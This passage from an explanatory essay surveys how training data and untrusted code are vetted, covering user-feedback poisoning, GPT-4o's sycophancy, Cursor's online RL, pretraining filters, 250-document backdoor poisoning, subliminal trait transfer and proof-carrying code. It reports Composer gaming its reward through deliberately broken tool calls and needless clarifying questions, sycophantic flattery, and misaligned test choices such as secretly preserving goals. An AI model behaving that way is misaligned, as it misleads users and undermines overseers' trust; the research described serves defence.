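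Xu and colleagues also trained a small version of the bot to imitate everything its users had typed, and its score on their automatic quality measure fell from 83.3% to 79.0%. Human judges rated 94.4% of the replies from their final system, BlenderBot 3x, as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. But BlenderBot 3x combined public feedback with paid labels and a training method that discouraged bad replies, so little of the improvement can be credited to the troll filter.

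Filters of this kind look for users whose labels conflict with everyone else's data. They may have little data for comparison when a hostile user votes on a subject that nobody else mentions. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user's prompts and votes could plant false facts, or a tendency to write insecure code, in test models with 7 billion parameters. The models' scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so an update gate that measured only general ability would have let the altered models through.

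In the main experiments, hostile votes made up a tenth of a small training set, a much larger share than one person could supply to a popular chatbot. But Hillel and colleagues point to research suggesting that the number of bad examples matters more than their share, so a popular chatbot's size may protect it less than expected.

### When honest ratings mislead

Users can also damage a model with honest feedback. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI reported no attack, but the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

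OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment isolating the effect of the votes.

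The update then passed most of its checks. It did well on OpenAI's standard tests. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the small group who received the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in the release process. It trusted the users' reaction over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

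The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes that OpenAI had just added to training. An update that won approval through flattery would score well in both training and the test. OpenAI also overruled its expert testers, who were a more independent check.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from two days of wider use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

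OpenAI also changed its release procedure. It was adding tests for sycophancy, and it said that problems with personality, reliability or deception could now block a launch even when the A/B results were good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before its general release. The volunteers' opinions may have the same bias as the earlier user feedback. The sycophancy tests and the power to block a launch seem more likely to catch a model that people like for bad reasons.

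Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta measured a similar conflict directly in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They trained a reward model to predict the heart reactions that people leave on about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's replies, then used it alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of a chatbot, with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on hearts.

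In a live test, the middle version received 9.7% more hearts than the first, and the version with the highest weight received 28% more. Both scored lower for helpfulness and safety. When training optimized too strongly for hearts, the model also began adding goodbyes such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation.

A troll filter would not have fixed this, because the people who left the hearts presumably meant them. Han and colleagues had a related problem with refusals, which users seldom reward even when the chatbot is right to refuse. Removing such examples from the data helped only slightly, so the researchers kept them and relied on the separate safety reward.

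They also found that, across ten earlier models not trained directly to earn hearts, the heart predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the predictor as a release check, but only together with tests of safety, factual accuracy and helpfulness. A model that says goodbye too often could easily pass the heart check.

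### Training several times a day

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains on live users much faster than any of these systems. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes the method. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and each accepted or rejected suggestion serves as feedback.

In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, showing it earns on average

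0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, and the benefit was fewer interruptions from unwanted ones.

This kind of training depends on speed because each update must be calculated from users' reactions to the current model. After an update, Cursor has reactions only to the previous version, so it has to release the new one to collect data for the next step. In 2025 each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours, and the published description includes no test between training and release.

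Cursor added such a test when it applied a similar method to Composer, a model that writes and edits code on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. Before each release, Cursor checks for significant regressions with a set of tests that includes its own CursorBench. In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

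Composer also found two ways to earn reward without doing better work. One arose from Cursor's data filter, which discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

The second habit was asking needless questions. The reward did not penalize Composer for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking for clarification. Cursor saw in its monitoring that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues do not say that the pre-release tests caught either habit.

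Cursor argues that live training makes such tricks easier to discover, because people trying to get work done object to faults that a simulated test might miss. This is plausible for broken tool calls and needless questions, which annoy programmers. It is less convincing for faults that users enjoy, as with GPT-4o, or faults they can't see. For example, a programmer may keep an edit that works but contains a security hole. Neither Cursor post discusses users who accept bad code on purpose.

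When releases are frequent, a fault that takes time to discover can also affect more versions. OpenAI needed about two days of wide use to recognise the problem with GPT-4o, and then returned to the previous version. At one release every five hours, Cursor could ship nine or ten versions in that time. Versions released after a faulty one would have learned from users' reactions to it, and a rollback would discard them all. Cursor could instead test each version on a small group of users for two days, but that would cut the maximum from about 34 releases a week to three or four, and most of the new data would still come from the old version.

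## Filtering web text before a model is trained on it

Cursor has at most a few hours to examine its users' feedback before the next version learns from it, but the developer of a new language model has more time. A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. The developer can vet that text before training starts, and has good reason to, because what a model learns is hard to remove later. These collections are too large for people to read (one discussed below has about 410 million documents), so software does nearly all the vetting.

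### What each stage removes

The filtering stage that takes the least work is a source list, which admits or excludes whole sites or collections without examining their contents. Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences, have used this approach. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (such as animals, plants and fungi), and the makers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. Excluding whole collections also removes sequences that a vaccine researcher might want the model to learn from.

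Deduplication removes copies and near-copies of text, which makes a model less likely to memorise passages. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists deduplication among the steps used to prepare a language model's data, alongside filters for "not safe for work" content and software that removes personal information. Deduplication loses little harmless text, since one copy stays, and it hinders anyone who tries to plant the same page thousands of times.

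The remaining stages judge what the text is about. Developers often reveal little about how they filter, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) described their method in detail in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. As a safer stand-in for that material, they used a set of published research papers on related topics, such as the genetics of viruses.

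The researchers had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 of these papers, then pruned the result to a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Software flagged every document containing at least two of them. On a labelled test set, the blocklist had a recall of 98%, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on the target topics. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 69% of the off-topic documents. This rate is far lower on ordinary web pages, because the test set consisted largely of scientific texts and pages the blocklist had already flagged. In the full web collection, it flagged 8.42% of documents, or about 35 million.

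A classifier can then check the flagged documents. O'Brien and colleagues trained a small language model on about 198,000 labelled examples to score each document between 0 and 1. They tried it on a smaller collection of high-quality text, which they used at the end of pretraining. The blocklist alone removed 9.36% of that collection, and the two stages together removed 4.96%, so the classifier kept nearly half of what the blocklist would have removed.

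The researchers removed every document that scored above 0.0105. A higher cut-off would have kept more, and a version set at 0.5 removed only 2.02% of the same collection. If the score were an accurate probability of harm, the admission rule from the first section would justify the 0.0105 cut-off when a harmful document does about 94 times as much damage as a harmless one does good.

Finally, people can check a random sample of what the software removed. O'Brien's team found that both filtering stages had rejected an article on oil prices that mentioned COVID-19, a Wikipedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. The team concluded that its filters probably had a high false alarm rate and that ordinary engineering could produce better ones.

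Filtering might improve if it removed only parts of a document instead of the whole. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites earlier findings that unwanted tokens often appear in otherwise harmless documents, and studies a filter that works on individual tokens.

### Keeping a model ignorant of dangerous biology

To test the filters, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. For the models trained on filtered text, they repeated some of it to reach that total.

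The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so they discarded 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second version, the model rated each answer separately and couldn't compare the options. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

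| Filter | Dangerous biology, multiple choice | Dangerous biology, answers rated separately | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When the models rated each answer separately, filtering lowered their scores to about the level of guessing. They still did better than guessing on multiple choice, perhaps because the options offered clues. Filtering hardly reduced general ability. The higher average in the last row comes mainly from a seven-point gain on one reading test. Filtering is unlikely to have caused that gain, so differences of a point or two probably mean little. The researchers also warn that standard tests could miss other effects of removing so much text.

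O'Brien and colleagues were mainly interested in open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune, meaning train further on a smaller set of examples. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning usually restore knowledge that developers have tried to suppress after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps, on 305 million tokens from papers about the filtered topics. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with existing safeguards. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, but it did not change the filtered models' scores.

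An attack of 10,000 steps is not long in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone who can run it that long can probably run it longer. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good material may be harder than paying for the computing. Creating the WMDP tests and their accompanying papers reportedly cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

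Filtering does not help when someone supplies the missing facts. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the abstract came with the question. A filtered model that can search the web could therefore use whatever it finds there. Circuit breaking made models worse at using such passages, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage. (A company that runs the model on its own servers could turn this to advantage, by giving only trusted users a database of the missing facts.)

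Later work has tried to make filtered knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also interrupted pretraining with steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. A model with a billion weights then needed over 20 times as much medical fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. Medicine was only their test subject, but it shows that a broad filter could remove a lot of useful knowledge. The effect of filtering may also depend on model size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cites work by Rathi and Radford, who tested language models with up to 1.8 billion weights and found that filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models.

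### Two hundred and fifty planted documents

The biology filter looks for honest writing on a known subject. Poisoning means planting text in training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. It is harder to filter out because the planted text could be about anything. To measure how much planted text an attacker would need, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, adding 100, 250 or 500 planted documents to their training text (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025).

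The attack was meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. Here, the model was supposed to produce gibberish after the phrase and write normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

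Suppose that a filter removes 99% of planted documents. One in a hundred survives, so an attacker who needs 250 survivors has to plant

250 / (1 − 0.99) = 25,000.

An attacker who needs 250 documents to get past a filter must make only 2,500 if the filter removes 90% of them, but 250,000 if it removes 99.9%. This assumes the filter misses documents at random. An attacker who finds a kind of document that always passes needs to make just 250 of that kind.

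Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a percentage of the training text, for example 0.1%. At the average length of the planted documents, 0.1% would be about 7,000 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest. Developers would then become safer just by training on more text. If the number of documents needed is fixed, more text doesn't dilute the attack, and it gives the attacker more places to plant documents and the developer more places to search.

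Stricter filters also discard more harmless documents. In a collection of 410 million, each additional percentage point of false alarms removes about four million of them. Human spot checks would hardly help, since a person who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 0.6% chance of finding even one of 250 planted ones. Using a list of trusted sources is no guarantee either, because an attacker could potentially alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, according to an estimate cited by Souly and colleagues.

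Gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining. In smaller experiments they found the same pattern with a model that switched from English to German, and with fine-tuned models that complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. They don't know whether subtler behaviour, such as sabotage by a software agent in particular situations, would require more documents. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, and they did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the safety training that commercial models receive. The result shows that an attacker may need very few documents to plant a backdoor, but the researchers did not carry out a complete attack on a finished product.

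### When bad text is useful

Toxic text, such as insults and hate speech, has long been an obvious thing to filter out. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that a filter that removed about 9% of one large collection reduced the model's scores for producing toxic text by about 18% on average, and its ability to recognise toxic text by about 1%. On those numbers, filtering seems worth the small loss in recognition.

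*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reached a different conclusion by also looking at what happens after pretraining. Models pretrained on more toxic text produced more of it at first, but they were also better at recognising it, and their internal representation of toxicity overlapped less with their representations of other things. As a result, standard methods for reducing toxicity worked better on models that had been trained on toxic text than on models that hadn't. However, too much toxic text could make the models harder to correct again.

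This seems to contradict the success of filtering in biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering affects knowledge and tendencies differently. A model can't reconstruct a precise laboratory fact if the few documents containing it are missing. But it can be rude without having read much abuse, because rudeness needs no special knowledge, and some exposure may help it learn what to avoid. They tested another group's models, which had been trained on data with toxic text filtered out, and found that these did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Their explanation fits the results so far, but they present it as a hypothesis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that filtering seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

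### Do stories about bad AI make AI worse?

Web text includes a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people, seize power or refuse to be switched off. Some researchers worry that a model could learn from it how an AI is expected to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this on models the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*, and used one of the unfiltered models from that paper as part of their baseline.

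The study compared four models. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, which took out about 9% of all documents. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus roughly 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems misbehaved in one model's synthetic documents and behaved well in the other's.

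The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. One action was misaligned (contrary to what the model's developers intend), such as secretly preserving the model's own goals in a successor. The researchers had written synthetic documents to match only one of two sets of scenarios, so they could use the other set to test whether the documents also affected behavior in situations they didn't cover.

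| Training text | Misaligned choices, matched scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the advantage remained after later training in conversation and safety. When given a standard instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

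The evidence that bad stories do harm is weaker. The share of misaligned choices rose from 45% to 51% in one set of scenarios and did not rise in the other. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the rise could mean that the model's choices had become closer to random. After the later training, the model trained on extra stories of misbehaviour did better than the one trained on ordinary text, which resembles the result with toxic language. The model trained on filtered text improved more, and did so in both sets of scenarios, but the blocklist had removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI along with the bad.

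Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their test is simple. It asks a small model to choose between two written options, which is weak evidence of what a more capable system would do with real tools over a long task. They had the resources for only one run of each model. Their good examples also didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly more generally. In the forum discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one commenter argued that a model needs to know about misbehaviour to learn the right lesson from imperfect training. One of the researchers replied that they did not expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI, because a model that knew little about AI would be less useful for safety research.

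The good examples had a cost of 2 to 4 percentage points on average across seven tests of ability. When the researchers added them throughout pretraining, the score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 66% to 55%. Adding them only in the last 1% of training reduced that loss to three points and kept most of the benefit. (Adding text is not a general solution, though. O'Brien and colleagues tried giving their models deliberately false biology, and found no convincing improvement over filtering.)

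### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

All of these filters depend on something in the text that a person or program could recognise as unwanted. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which the text contains nothing recognisable as unwanted. It arises when developers train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher, which is common practice.

In the simplest version, the researchers give the teacher a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. They ask it to continue lists of numbers, remove anything that refers to the trait, and fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, which look like any other numbers. When they ask the student about its favourite animal, it names owls more often than it did before fine-tuning.

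The same thing happened with a more serious trait, misalignment. Nature Asia's summary (2026) of the peer-reviewed version reports that students trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers went on to produce harmful answers, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations.

The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student come from the same base model, the pretrained model from which developers make more specialised versions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a possible explanation, arguing that the student picks up a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that pushes a model's behaviour in one direction when added to its internal activity. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activity in roughly this way, leaving slight statistical traces in everything it writes. A student with the same internal layout can reproduce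 the shift by learning to imitate those traces, but in a model with a different layout they would not correspond to owls.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small addition to the weights and leaving the originals unchanged. If that is right, the risk may be lower for developers who retrain all the weights. However, the most reliable results came from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The traits in the original experiments were also simple, such as favourite animals and trees.

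Other studies suggest the problem could be wider than the first experiments showed. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a student can also acquire traits related to the teacher's, so a test for the teacher's exact trait may miss some of the change. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) examines chains of models, each trained on the output of the one before. When the trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly in later generations.

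Reading the training data more carefully won't solve this, because neither a human reader nor a blocklist would find anything to flag in a list such as "845, 778, 982". Specialised tools may do better. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tries to describe the hidden influence in words, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits from changes in the student's weights, without the training data. Both are research methods, and the second can only find a trait after the student has learned it.

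If provenance records show which model wrote each item and what base model it came from, a developer can test that teacher model for bad behaviour before training, or use a teacher with a different base. Using a different base isn't always convenient. Beam's developers, for example, trained a separate safety model from their own pretrained checkpoint and used it as one of two teachers for the final model. Nothing suggests that this passed on a hidden fault, but Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student shared a base, so the teacher needs as much testing as the student.

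The records also have to show what selected the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a related technique in which a model with a trait selects examples that agree with it from existing data, without writing any itself. A record that named only the original writers would miss that model's influence.

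## Running programs from untrusted authors: sandboxes, proofs and self-rewriting machines

A list of numbers can pass a hidden trait to a model even when a reader would find nothing objectionable in it. A stranger's program can also hide its purpose, but the computer running it can restrict what it does at each step, or require a proof that it is safe before running it. Computer scientists developed both methods in the 1990s for ordinary software, which gains abilities from outside code much as an agent gains them from skills. The same choice of methods arises when a machine rewrites its own program, because the machine is then the untrusted author.

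### Confining a program's memory

The database system POSTGRES lets users add code for new kinds of data, such as polygons. A bug in that code could overwrite the database's memory. The usual protection is to run the code as a separate process, whose memory the hardware keeps apart, but calls between processes are slow. On one 1993 test machine, a round trip between processes took 205 microseconds, compared with 0.1 for an ordinary call within a program. A single query could need more than a million calls.

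In *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (1993), Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues kept the outside code in the same memory space and altered its instructions instead. They gave the code a block of memory whose addresses all begin with the same digits. Suppose addresses have four digits and the block runs from 7000 to 7999. Before each write whose address can't be checked in advance, two added instructions replace the address's first digit with a 7. A write to 7310 is unaffected, but a write to 2310, which belongs to the database, goes to 7310, so the faulty code can damage only its own data. Similar instructions keep the program from jumping to code outside its own area.

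A hostile program might skip the added instructions and jump straight to the write. To guard against this, the method reserves a few registers, the processor's small working stores, for the added instructions alone. Every such write takes its address from a reserved register, which holds a permitted address even if the program jumps into the middle of the sequence. A checker confirms this before the code loads. Trusted code decides whether to allow requests to the operating system, such as a request to delete a file.

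The added instructions slowed a set of test programs by an average of 4.3% on each of two machines. Individual results ranged from 13.3% slower to 4.3% faster, and the researchers suspected that some programs sped up because their instructions happened to be better arranged in the processor's cache. Confining reads as well, which keeps the outside code from seeing other data, raised the average slowdown to 21.8% on one machine and 17.6% on the other.

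The benefit came from cheaper calls, which now took between 1 and 3 microseconds. Wahbe and colleagues write the net saving over separate processes as

(1 − r)c − hd,

where c is the share of time spent on calls between the two sides, d the share spent in the outside code, h the slowdown of that code, and r the new call time divided by the old. If calls take 10% of the time and the outside code the other 90%, a 4.3% slowdown pays for itself once calls are 39% faster. Theirs were about 99% faster. In POSTGRES, confinement slowed four queries by 1.7% to 5.7%, against an estimated 19% to 39% with separate processes.

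This method, called software fault isolation, is still in use. Kolosick, Narayan and colleagues count WebAssembly, which web browsers use to run outside code, among its toolkits. Software fault isolation can admit almost any program because it doesn't check what the program is for. For the same reason, a polygon function that calculates the wrong area will still run inside its block, and the database will store the wrong answer.

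### A proof from the author

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) presents a method called proof-carrying code. The program's author supplies a formal proof that the program is safe, and the host only has to check that proof before running the program. The host in the paper was a kernel, the central part of an operating system, where one faulty program can crash the whole computer.

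The kernel's designer first publishes a safety policy that defines which actions are safe, what the kernel guarantees when it starts the program, and which rules of logic a proof may use. A mechanical procedure then goes through the program from the last instruction to the first and produces one logical statement. If that statement is true, the program follows the policy. The program's author proves the statement and sends the proof with the program. The kernel works out the statement again from the code it received and checks that the proof proves it.

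In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a tag and a number for each user. A user's program may read both, but it may change the number only if the tag is not zero. Suppose the program reads both, stops if the tag is zero, and otherwise adds one to the number. The statement to prove is then roughly

the tag and the number are readable, and (tag ≠ 0 → the number is writable).

This statement follows directly from the kernel's guarantees. If someone deletes the test of the tag, the condition before the arrow disappears, leaving the statement that the number is always writable. The guarantees don't imply that, so the old proof fails and the kernel rejects the program. The kernel accepts an altered program only if it still satisfies the policy.

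The kernel therefore doesn't need to know or trust the author. Necula and Lee contrast this with digital signatures, which show where a program came from but not whether it is safe.

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that examine each incoming piece of network traffic and decide whether an application should receive it. The policy let a filter read the packet and a small scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards. They wrote four filters by hand in the processor's own instructions.

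| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| Internet packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| Two types of packet exchanged between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| Packets for one destination port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

After this one check, the filters ran at full speed. On 200,000 packets recorded from a university network, they were about ten times faster than the standard Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which interpreted each filter and checked its actions as it ran, and about 25% faster than filters under software fault isolation. For the last filter in the table, the time saved made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets compared with BPF, and after 28,000 compared with fault isolation. That network carried about 1,000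 packets a second, so this took about one second compared with BPF and half a minute compared with fault isolation.

The hard part was producing the proofs. The packet filters had no loops, and a simple theorem prover could usually prove them safe in 5 to 10 seconds. For a short routine with a loop, Necula and Lee had to write by hand an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. They considered this the main obstacle to automating the method. The proofs also covered only safety, so a filter that rejected every packet would have satisfied the policy.

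### Safe programs that Linux rejects

Linux does most of the checking in the kernel, so a program's author doesn't have to supply a proof. Its eBPF system, a much-extended descendant of BPF, lets administrators load programs into a running kernel, for example to direct network traffic or monitor performance. Before a program loads, a part of the kernel called the verifier simulates its possible paths and tracks the range of values each register could hold, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*. If any of those values could make the program access memory outside its permitted area, the verifier rejects it.

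Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example of a safe program that fails this test. The program has an 800-byte buffer. It first writes between 0 and 800 bytes and records the number as u. It then writes more data starting at position u, up to a maximum of 800 − u bytes. However large u is, the second write can reach no further than

u + (800 − u) = 800.

The verifier tracks the starting position and the length separately. Each can be anything from 0 to 800, so it calculates

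[0, 800] + [0, 800] = [0, 1600]

and rejects the program for possibly writing up to position 1,600. That would require u to be 800 in one place and 0 in the other, but the verifier has kept no record that the two values are linked.

Such false alarms force developers to rewrite programs that already work. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, searched the histories of popular eBPF projects and collected 72 changes that developers had made to get safe programs past the verifier. The most common change, made in 27 cases, was to break up or simplify a program that exceeded the verifier's complexity limits. The developers of one program, a cache for web data, had to divide it into seven parts when two would have been enough, though Linux has since raised that limit. Because Jia and colleagues looked specifically for such cases, their count doesn't measure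 how often false alarms happen.

*Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) points out that the verifier's error messages show where it stopped, which may be far from where it lost track of a fact it needed. When researchers gave a language model a better indication of where that happened, it repaired 38 of 75 rejected programs on the first attempt, up from 22.

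*The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) warns that a logical bug in the verifier can also let unsafe programs through, and that the verifier's size and frequent changes make such bugs hard to avoid. Jia and colleagues add that in practice eBPF now protects the kernel mainly from the mistakes of trusted administrators. eBPF's developers have largely given up on accepting programs from users without special privileges.

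### Why no checker gets every program right

Sun and Su, in *Lazy Abstraction Refinement with Proof*, set two goals for a verifier: it should prove that every safe program is safe, and never conclude that an unsafe program is safe. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953, rules out a verifier that meets both goals for all programs. No program can correctly answer, for every program, a question about what that program does when it runs, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

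A perfect safety checker is impossible because it could tell us whether any given program will ever finish, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do. To test a program P, we would confine it in a sandbox so that it can do no harm, then add an instruction after it that erases the kernel's memory. The combined program is unsafe if P eventually finishes and safe if P runs forever, so the checker's answer would tell us whether P finishes. A real checker must sometimes reject a safe program, accept an unsafe one, or fail to give an answer.

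The theorem applies to programs with no limit on time or memory. An eBPF program must finish, so a checker could in principle try every possible input. The buffer example has only 801 possible values of u, so checking them all would be easy. But a program that reads two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and the kernel has to finish checking in a reasonable time. *SafeBPF* (2024) reports that the verifier rejects programs with unbounded loops and any program with more than a million instructions. The verifier rejects the buffer program because it uses a fast, approximate method, and a better method could accept the program.

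Sun (2025), in *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, proposed a form of proof-carrying code for the Linux kernel. When the kernel's verifier can't establish that a program is safe, it sends the unresolved question to an ordinary program outside the kernel. That program can use an automatic prover with more than 500,000 lines of code. The kernel doesn't have to trust the prover, because it checks the returned proof with about 5,000 lines of its own code. The verifier then accepted 403 (79%) of 512 programs it had previously rejected. In a reply, the Linux developer Alexei Starovoitov (2025) asked why Sun had counted 512 when his collection held about 1,500 program files, and noted that many of the failures were similar. The 79% may therefore come from solving a few common problems many times.

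The kernel also has to be able to trust the checker. Necula and Lee's checker took up about five pages. Sun's is much larger, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. It left some steps of a proof unchecked, and the researchers could forge proofs that made the kernel accept unsafe programs. They wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved with a computer's help that it accepts only valid proofs. Keel rejected the forged proofs and ran 1.3 times as fast as Sun's checker. Its guarantee still depends on the correctness of the part of the verifier that states what must be proved, and of the compiler that turns Keel into machine code.

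### A machine that demands proof of its own changes

In all these systems, the host checks only whether a program will stay within its limits. A learning system that changes itself also needs to check whether the change will help. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical machine that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help.

The machine starts with two programs, one that deals with the world and one that searches for proofs. It also has axioms, statements it takes as given, which describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known of its environment and the rewards it should seek. The value of its situation at time t is the total reward it can expect for the rest of its life, which ends at time T:

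u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)].

The proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now gives a higher u than leaving the code as it is. When it finds both, the machine makes the change, which may replace any part of its code, including the proof searcher.

If the machine leaves its code unchanged, it keeps searching and might find a better rewrite. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected reward from 100 to 110, but continuing the search would raise it to 115. The rewrite has to beat 115, so the machine keeps searching. Schmidhuber proves that any change the machine does make is therefore globally optimal, given its axioms and its initial method of searching for proofs.

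This is about as strict as an update gate can be. If the axioms are true, the machine never adopts a rewrite that it should have expected to do harm. But it must also ignore every improvement whose value it can't prove, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Schmidhuber is not troubled by this, arguing that humans can't do much either if no proof exists. But people keep many useful practices without a proof, as the Tukanoan cooks do with manioc.

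### Trusting a successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes a further difficulty. Suppose a machine acts only on what it can prove in a formal system T, and is considering a successor that will do the same. The machine can't examine all the successor's future decisions, because many will depend on situations that haven't arisen. It needs a general assurance that whenever T proves an action is safe, the action is safe.

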